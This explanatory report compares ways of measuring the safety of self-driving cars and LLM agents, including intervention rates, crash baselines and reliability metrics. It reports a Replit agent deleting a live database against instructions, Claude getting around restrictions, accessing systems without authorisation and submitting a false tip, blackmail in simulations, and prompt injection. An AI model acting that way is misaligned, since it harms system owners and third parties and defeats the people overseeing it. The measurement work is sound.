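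The reports also left out a lot of driving, including tests in other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which allows a company to run a commercial service. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper, but its disengagement figure for 2025 covers only 3.3 million test miles. Tesla had no figure for 2025 because it logged no autonomous test miles in California, CBT News reported.

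Miles per disengagement may reveal little about Waymo's progress. Its cars drove 29,945 miles per disengagement in 2020, according to *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021). The 2025 figure is more than a third lower, yet by September 2025 Waymo was providing over a million passenger trips a month in California. Waymo may have kept its safety drivers for newer software and harder streets, but the score isn't enough to confirm this.

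On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted rules that no longer require disengagement reports, which it concluded "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must instead submit monthly reports of each time a test driver took over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably. They must report these takeovers regardless of how simulations predict the event would have ended. The requirement starts 120 days after the rules take effect, which would be late August 2026 if they took effect on adoption.

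Companies must report immobilisations of driverless cars, in which a car gets stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. The reports include how many minutes the car stood there before a person drove it, which is much like the response time that Steinfeld and colleagues proposed.

The new count of takeovers should be easier to interpret because it leaves out routine ones. But companies still have to decide whether a driver was responding to a failure or just being cautious. If a driver brakes because the car seems not to have detected a cyclist, it may be hard to tell afterwards whether the car would have stopped.

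### Interventions and LLM agents

For LLM agents, the simplest measure is the intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a person intervenes. The refund agent's rate is 150 ÷ 1,000, or 15%. Some evaluators might divide by actions instead. If the agent took 20 actions per request, the rate for the same trial would be 0.75%, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per task or per action.

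The intervention rate also depends on the work. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes how agents often need human confirmation for risky actions. A shop that handles more large refunds would therefore have a higher rate with the same agent.

A single rate also mixes tasks that went well with tasks that went badly. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose two metrics that take success into account:

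- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of interventions on the tasks that the agent completes successfully.
- **TCR@k**, short for task completion rate, is the share of all tasks that the agent completes successfully with no more than *k* interventions each.

If the shop counts only requests completed within its rules as successes, the refund agent has a load of 130. It completed 908 − 130 = 778 requests properly without help, so its TCR@0 is 77.8%. Allowing one intervention per request adds the other 130, so its TCR@1 is 90.8%. No request had more than one intervention, so the rate stays at 90.8% for any higher *k*.

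The load can be misleading on its own. If the agent had failed all 130 requests in which a clerk helped, its load would have been a perfect score of zero, but its TCR@1 would have fallen to 77.8%.

Kolluri and colleagues developed the metrics to evaluate defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The defences label data as trusted or untrusted. If untrusted data may have influenced an important action, such as sending a file, the agent needs a person's approval. Earlier evaluations made these defences look bad because they compared protected agents that got no approvals with unprotected agents that effectively had unlimited ones.

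The new metrics allow a fairer comparison. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, a basic agent had to ask before every important action. Running on OpenAI's o3-mini model, it completed 24.3% of the tasks without needing an approval. Prudentia, an agent that takes the security rules into account when it plans, completed 59.1%.

Nobody supervised these runs. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed a person would have given it. Some of Prudentia's advantage comes from asking broader questions. If an email lists ten jobs, the agent can ask its user to vouch for the whole email once, where another agent would ask for ten approvals. The user's one decision then has to be right about all ten jobs.

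A system that needs less help doesn't always get better results. In *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026) measure autonomy from records of how agents and others delegate tasks, consult and collaborate. They tried the measure on a simulated beer supply chain and found only a weak link between autonomy and costs. Greater autonomy helped the companies furthest from the customer and harmed those closest.

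### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from everyday use. It covers sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and about a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. The researchers couldn't link the actions of customers' agents into sessions, so their findings about how supervision changes with experience come from Claude Code alone.

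They timed each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat.

The rise was steady and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and suggests that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. But turn length, like neglect time, can increase just because an agent is slower. It also differs from the time horizon used by the evaluation organisation METR, which is based on how long a task would take a person.

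Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. It acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings push beginners towards approvals. The experienced users may also have supervised differently from the start. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was an unusually heavy user.

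The intervention count depends heavily on which kinds of intervention it includes. As users gained experience, they gave fewer approvals and interrupted more often, so they would appear to be giving less help if only approvals were counted and more if only interruptions were counted.

### When people stop looking

The main objection to counting interventions is that the count also falls when people stop paying attention. In the shop's trial, the agent failed to complete 80 requests and broke a rule in 12 that it did complete. A clerk intervened in only 20 of these 92, so the count missed the other 72. If the clerks had all gone home, the intervention rate would have dropped from 15% to zero without any improvement in the agent.

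The number of interventions can also stay the same when people stop paying attention. Kolluri and colleagues warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people receive so many requests that they approve them without thinking. If a clerk approves every refund after one second, each approval still counts as one intervention. Distrust, however, does change what is measured. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who doubt a robot step in sooner, which shortens its measured neglect time.

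How often people are involved in an agent's work can also be a poor measure of how much help it needs. In Anthropic's data on its customers' agents, people appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is more likely because people find it impractical to approve every step of a long task than because agents need less help with complex work.

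One remedy is to define in advance what counts as needing help and measure that instead of what supervisors do. Olsen and Goodrich describe a test in which the evaluator gives the robot a random starting point and goal, leaves it alone, and times how long it stays effective. California's new failure reports and the policy checks behind TCR@k follow the same principle.

The result is then only as good as the definition. In their experiments, Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before the robot detected a problem, for example when the robot was heading into a dead end. A test based on speed towards the goal would have rated that robot effective until it got stuck. The rules Kolluri and colleagues use cover only security, so an agent that misunderstood its instructions could pass every check.

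Evaluators can also measure the clerks' attention separately. If clerks intervened less often but took longer to notice the agent's requests, the shop would have reason to suspect that inattention explained the drop in interventions.

Checking the outcome of every task, including those in which nobody intervened, is a stronger safeguard, and TCR@0 requires it. If the clerks stop looking, a request that needed their help will go wrong and won't count as a success, so inattention can't raise the score unless the help was unnecessary. But someone other than the clerks has to check the results for broken rules as well as unfinished work.

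Intervention counts are easier to interpret alongside outcomes, as figures from Anthropic show. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among its staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Careless supervision could also have reduced interventions, but it would not explain the higher success rate. The evidence is weaker because Anthropic relied on Claude to judge which tasks succeeded.

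Another remedy is to make the system ask for help, so that less depends on a person's vigilance. Norton, Admoni and colleagues (2022) developed metrics for robots that assess their own proficiency before, during or after a task. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic accepts that it may not be asking at the right moments. Counting requests for help would not reveal this problem, because an agent could score well by asking many trivial questions and then delete the wrong file.

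Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. The company sells such an agent and would benefit from that policy, but confirmation fatigue is a good reason to doubt that requiring approval for every action would make agents safer. The case for relying on experienced users to step in is weaker, because the study counted their interruptions but not the errors they missed.

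## Counting the harm a system does in use

Approvals and interruptions matter mainly because they prevent harm, so road-safety researchers prefer to count the harm. They divide the number of harmful events by the exposure (the amount of operation observed) and compare the result with the rate for people doing the same work.

A harm rate is closer to ISO/IEC's definition of safety than a level of autonomy or a tally of approvals is. The rate includes the mistakes that supervisors missed. It also allows a comparison with people, which would help a shop choose between an agent and a clerk.

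A count of incidents can mislead if it ignores how much the system was used. US operators of automated cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found 537 relevant incidents for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025, and classified the harm as increasing. But Waymo, the largest operator, passed 100 million autonomous miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026, so it drove as far in about seven months as in all the years before. The number of crashes could double even if the number per mile fell.

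### How much clean operation is enough

Suppose a system causes harm at random, at a rate of *r* per task. The chance that one task goes without harm is 1 − *r*, and the chance that *n* tasks in a row do is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*, an evaluator needs a clean run so long that it would happen only 5% of the time if the rate were *r*:

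e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *r*

In the RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

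The same formula gives much smaller numbers for more common events.

| Event | Rate to rule out | Clean exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Road death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Severe violation by the refund agent | 1 per 10,000 tasks | 30,000 tasks |

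These figures are best cases, since a single death would raise the first to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a fatality rate like the human one to within 20% would require observing (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At that rate, the same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. They concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving alone before they sell the cars.

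At 1,000 requests a month, the refund agent would take two and a half years to complete 30,000 tasks, and the developer would probably replace the underlying model before then. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent and resemble future ones. A fraudster who finds a weakness will use it repeatedly, and a long run of honest customers is little evidence of how well the agent handles fraud.

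The shop's agent committed two high-severity violations in 1,000 tasks, which gives a 95% interval for its true rate of about 0.24 to 7.2 per 1,000. If human clerks commit one severe violation per 1,000 requests, the agent's rate could be anywhere from about a quarter of theirs to seven times theirs. To bring the one-sided 95% upper limit on the agent's rate down to 1 in 10,000, the trial would have to reach about 63,000 tasks without a third severe violation.

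### Waymo's crashes and the human baseline

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles, too few for any conclusion about injuries. Its successor, Waymo, has since driven enough miles for a comparison of its injury rate with that of human drivers.

The newest peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo (2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver ("rider-only" miles). According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists. Among the eleven crash types it compared, the largest reduction was 96%, for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

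Waymo's *Safety Impact* data hub extends the analysis to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. Its human baseline takes several steps to build:

1. Start with police crash records and total miles driven in each area.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, leaving out freeways.
3. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most.
4. For injury crashes, raise the human figure, because an estimated 32% never reach police records.

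The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treat the figure for human drivers as exact.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
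| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Chance cannot explain reductions of this size. The serious-injury figure is the least certain because it rests on three crashes and because Waymo leaves a case out of that category until it obtains the police report. The hub also groups deaths with serious injuries, so the 271.3 million miles do not by themselves meet RAND's test, though the distance is almost the same as the one RAND requires.

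The reductions vary a great deal by type of crash. For crashes with a reported injury:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

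Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front more easily than it can avoid being hit by a careless driver behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

That study matters because its authors work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers, and not for Waymo. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police than human drivers did. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates per million miles as 1.28 crashes for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate covers roughly 50 million driverless miles, which means about 64 crashes. Allowing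 only for chance, the true reduction would be somewhere between 60% and 76%.

### Which driver, which roads and which crashes

Both comparisons favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage depends on the baseline.

The average for human drivers includes both careful and dangerous people. According to figures cited by Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. A machine could therefore beat the average while driving no better than a sober, attentive person. The average car is also older than a Waymo, so an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles used a second baseline of new cars with modern driver-assistance features. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer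 than drivers of the new cars, so the age of people's cars explains little of the gap.

People who drive for a living may be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared automated cars in San Francisco with human drivers for Uber and other ride-hail services, who make similar trips on similar streets. It found that automated cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the human drivers. But it had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo's pilot service, and much more evidence on driverless cars exists now.

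The choice of roads has a larger effect. Freeways have far fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so including them in the baseline would make human drivers look safer, while excluding them limits the conclusions to city streets. Even within cities, the human crash rate varies more than Waymo's. On Waymo's hub, its injury-crash rate per million miles is 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.86 in Los Angeles, compared with human rates of 6.71 and 2.49. Waymo's reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human rate in San Francisco is so high.

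The IIHS results reverse the order. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, which makes San Francisco Waymo's worst city of the three instead of its best. The two sources don't contradict each other, because they cover different years and different crashes. In Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles, its crash rate was slightly higher than the human one, according to 凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The same report gives the share of crashes on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour as half for Waymo and 8% for humans.

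The comparison with human drivers also depends on which crashes are counted. Operators must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, and in 41% of Waymo's reported collisions neither vehicle's speed changed by even 1 mile per hour. People rarely call the police about such minor contact, so comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records would make Waymo look worse than it should. Analysts therefore have to discard the minor collisions or adjust the human figures. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes includes an adjustment for unreported human injuries, and would be about 74% without it. Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate behind the adjustment may not fit the cities where it operates.

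Teoh and colleagues instead read the operators' written accounts and kept the 22% of crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported. This method depends on complete accounts, and Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that they are often incomplete. Jang had a language model apply a similar test. Among crashes for which the operator's form named a police agency, the model judged 47% not reportable, nearly always because the written account never mentioned the police. Human readers would face the same gaps, so the IIHS figure for Waymo's crash rate may be too low, although including crashes that a reasonable person only might have reported raises it.

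Jang also found that towing, a common sign of a serious crash, can mislead because operators recover an automated car whenever it can't continue by itself, even if only a sensor is broken. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, and in 159 the other vehicle did. When Jang counted crashes with any tow, reversing crashes made up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained.

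The other problem is that about half of the driverless crashes involved a car without passengers, so there was nobody inside it to hurt. Among the crashes that Jang compared for severity, 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones caused an injury. Leaving out the empty cars raises the driverless figure to 44%, so they account for about 42% of the gap. This weakens any claim that Waymo's crashes are less severe because it drives better. Empty cars do little to explain the 93% reduction in pedestrian injuries, since they are just as dangerous to pedestrians.

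Jang's study compares types of crash and needs no mileage, so it covers every operator that reports crashes. Without mileage, however, it cannot determine whether any operator crashes more or less often than people do. Few operators publish their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues call for better national data. Without such data, the good results for Waymo support no conclusion about its competitors. Those results don't cover all of Waymo's own service either. Liu, Boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, note that it had opened to the public in ten US cities by early 2026, while the data hub lists mileage for five areas.

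### Near misses and other leading indicators

No one can calculate a crash rate until people have been hurt, and a rate that combines several years of driving can hide a bad software update. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective and relies on a safety case to decide whether its software is ready.

Engineers look for leading indicators, which are frequent, mostly harmless events whose rate should rise and fall with the rate of serious harm. One example is a near miss between vehicles, which an evaluator might count each time their time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and gaining on it by 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

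Evaluators can also count minor crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) points out that low-severity events happen much more often than severe ones, so measuring them takes fewer miles. Waymo then had 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, enough to detect moderate or large differences in minor events but not in the worst ones. The events included simulated collisions, which Waymo's engineers calculated would have occurred if the operator had not taken over.

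Before any of these indicators can replace crash counts, someone has to show that it predicts crashes for the kind of driver in question. A near miss for a distracted person may be a comfortable margin for a computer that reacts immediately. Cars that brake hard to avoid every pedestrian could record many near misses but few injuries.

Waymo's data show that the number of injury crashes can be a poor predictor of the number of serious ones. Human drivers in the baseline have about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would imply about ten serious ones, but it had three. The ratio depends somewhat on the correction for unreported injuries, but without that correction the prediction would be even further off, at about 15. In this case the method overestimated serious crashes, but it would underestimate them for a system that avoided small bumps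 and sometimes failed at high speed.

Simulation can estimate a crash rate without waiting for crashes on the road. *TeraSim* (2025) ran Autoware Universe, a free self-driving program, through about 6,000 episodes of simulated traffic and recorded a crash about every 240 miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate the paper gives for an average human driver. The simulation supplied perfect information about nearby vehicles and traffic lights, so the crashes reflect the program's driving decisions rather than errors in detecting them. But comparing a simulated rate with a real one is fair only if simulated human drivers would crash about as often as real people do. If a test uses a fixed list of dangerous scenarios, a failure in one out of ten can't be converted into a crash rate unless the evaluator knows how often each scenario occurs on the road.

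An indicator can also stop being a reliable sign of safety once it becomes a target, as disengagements did in California. A developer judged on time to collision could make its cars follow so far behind other vehicles that they obstruct traffic.

### Why AI agents have no harm rate

Nobody has published a figure for AI agents comparable to Waymo's crashes per million miles. Drivers, insurers and police broadly agree on what a crash is, and miles are an obvious measure of exposure. There is no settled definition of a harmful incident for agents, and no settled measure of exposure.

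In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. He later recovered the data, so a count of permanent losses would leave out the incident, even though a count of violations would include it as a severe one.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, presents the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its model Claude had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic sorted the actions into four categories:

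- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind an access token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own web-page tool

Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The categories describe how the agent overstepped, so they would suit a count of violations better than a count of harm. Running commands on somebody else's server and shortening a link also differ greatly in severity, so a total that included both would mean little.

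On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it told a Philadelphia website for unsolved murders that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October. Such incidents are harder to notice than a crash, which leaves a damaged car and usually an angry driver. This tip sat in a spam folder for almost twelve weeks, and similar ones elsewhere could go unnoticed for good.

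Public incident databases don't settle the definition. The OECD's monitor lists a laboratory finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail and cheat in high-pressure simulations. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) files the finding under "incident or hazard" but states that no real-world harm occurred. Such warnings are useful, but a total that included them alongside the Replit deletion could not serve as the numerator of a harm rate.

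The denominator of a harm rate is harder still to establish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It then found the fourth in a batch of transcripts that the search had missed, and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

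Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000, and four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The second rate is over 2,500 times lower, even though Claude's behaviour is the same and the wider search found no other case as serious. Most of the extra transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to break into anything. The rate should be calculated using only the tests in which Claude could have reached a real system.

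Staged tests can give a rate of harm because the number of runs is known. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But the testers had asked the model to break into a simulated network and allowed internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off, so this rate doesn't show how often a customer's agent would take such actions.

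Developers can also monitor everyday outputs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, cites a monitoring result in which fewer than 0.01% of completions involved getting around a restriction. A completion is a single output from the model, and an agent may produce dozens in one task. If each of 20 completions carried a risk of 0.01%, the risk for the whole task would be about 0.2%, or 1 in 500. A shop would want to know the risk per task and how many of those cases cost anyone money.

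A usable rate would need a precise question that specifies the systems, the event, the exposure and the period. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* gives an example about cars. For the shop, the question might be how many refunds its agent sends to the wrong person per 10,000 requests in a year. Staff would have to audit random samples of finished requests from both the agent and the human clerks, because customers who receive somebody else's money may not complain. Waymo's researchers could draw on decades of police records for their baseline, but few shops have counted how often a clerk sends a refund to the wrong customer.

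## Measuring reliability apart from success

Reliability means steady, predictable behaviour across repeated runs and changed conditions. A shop can test the reliability of the agent that handles its refunds with a small set of requests, by running each one several times, rewording it, or making one of the agent's tools fail on purpose. It can learn more from these tests than from months of monitoring, which might record too few harmful refunds to calculate a useful rate.

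In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue that an average success rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know, such as whether the agent would do the same thing twice, cope with a disturbance, recognise when it is likely to fail, or limit the damage when it does. They cite the Replit deletion, an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator agent, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. All three agents had been judged capable in internal assessments.

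Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues think this definition can't yet apply to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure, what mix of requests an agent will meet, or under what conditions it should work. They offer twelve metrics as a working substitute, grouped into four dimensions that recur in safety standards for aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and railways.

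| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether the runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Action order | Whether they take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Whether they cost about the same time and money |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
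| | Environment | How much survives when data formats and tool interfaces change |
| | Prompt | How much survives when somebody rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether it is more confident about its successes than its failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
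| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks without a violation |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### Consistency and pass^k

To measure outcome consistency, an evaluator runs each task several times, works out the success rate *p* for that task, and averages this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

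A task that the agent solves in 4 of 5 runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and one that it solves in 3 of 5 scores 0.04. A task scores 1 if the agent either solves it every time or fails it every time. The reasoning is that dependable failure is easier to manage, because a shop that knows which requests its agent can't handle can send them to a clerk.

A related metric, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds in all *k* runs. It is much stricter than pass@k, the chance that the agent succeeds at least once in *k* runs. Suppose two refund agents both complete 92% of requests. Agent A always fails the same 8%, and agent B has an 8% chance of failing any request.

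| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 92% | 92% |
| pass@5 | 92% | over 99.99% |
| pass^5 | 92% | 66% |
| Outcome consistency (over many runs) | 1 | 0.71 |

B looks almost perfect on pass@5, but a customer gets only one attempt. An agent also gets no credit on pass^5 for failing consistently, so that measure suits a buyer who wants the work done. An engineer who wants to study how consistent an agent is, separately from how often it succeeds, can use outcome consistency instead.

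Outcome consistency scores erratic agents too high when there are few runs, because a few runs can agree by luck. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but on average it would score 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three.

The first version of the formula had a worse problem. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its current results, it gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, so four successes out of five counted the same as an almost even split. Outside readers noticed the mistake, and the team corrected it in the final version of the paper.

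### Robustness and predictability

All three robustness metrics use the same ratio, with a maximum of 1:

robustness = accuracy under the disturbance ÷ normal accuracy

If the refund agent completed 92% of ordinary requests but 69% of requests with abbreviations and typing errors, its prompt robustness would be 0.75.

To measure predictability, the evaluator asks the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. The Brier score compares that confidence with the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

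Brier score = 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)²

An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 if it succeeded and 0.81 if it failed, so it pays heavily for confident mistakes.

A good Brier score can still be of little practical use. If the refund agent reported 92% confidence on every request, its calibration would be perfect and its Brier score would be 0.93. But its discrimination would be 0.5, no better than guessing, and the shop could not tell which requests to check.

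### Why safety stays out of the average

The shop's trial provides everything the safety metrics need. The agent broke a rule in 20 of 1,000 tasks, so its compliance is 0.98. Rabanser and colleagues give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, and count only the worst violation in each task. With 18 low-severity violations and two high-severity ones:

- mean severity = (18 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) ÷ 20 = 0.325
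- harm severity score = 1 − 0.325 = 0.675
- safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × mean severity = 1 − 0.02 × 0.325 = 0.9935

A score of 0.9935 looks excellent even though it includes two severe events. An agent with 26 low-severity violations and no severe ones would get the same score. The harm severity score is even harder to interpret alone. If the shop prevented all 18 minor violations, this score would fall from 0.675 to 0, because every remaining violation would be severe.

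The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They want users to treat safety as a separate constraint, so that good results on the other measures cannot offset violations.

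That is a good reason, but it also applies to the safety score, which averages over tasks. A direct limit on high-severity violations, such as one per 10,000 requests, would protect a shop better, but the framework doesn't propose such a limit.

### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks, leaving out 24 that contained errors.

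The test procedure had several parts:

1. Run each task five times, with the model's randomness setting at zero where the developer allows it.
2. Reword each task in five ways, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users.
3. Inject faults such as timeouts and server errors into tool calls, with a probability of 20% per call.
4. Rename data fields and change the format of dates and times.
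5. Ask the agent how confident it is.
6. Have another model, GPT-4o, read the record of each run and look for violations.

The team concluded that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in capability. Three of the tracker's pages give more detail: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

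| τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Consistency of outcomes improved only slightly on τ-bench. The paper describes five runs of each task, but the published scores fit three. Assuming three runs, GPT-5.5 had the same outcome every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, compared with 20 for GPT-5.2 and 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. The gain of two tasks over two years could easily be chance.

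But Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mostly because it kept failing. The same scores imply that its pass^3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs, was at most 12% (3 of 26 tasks), compared with at least 69% (18 of 26) for GPT-5.5. That is a large improvement for a shop that wants requests handled properly every time.

The effect is stronger on GAIA. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku has an accuracy of 12.9% and an outcome consistency of 0.84, which no other model exceeds. GPT-5.5 has an accuracy of 62.8% and an outcome consistency of 0.60. On both benchmarks, agents were more consistent in the kinds of action they chose than in the order they took them. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a problem.

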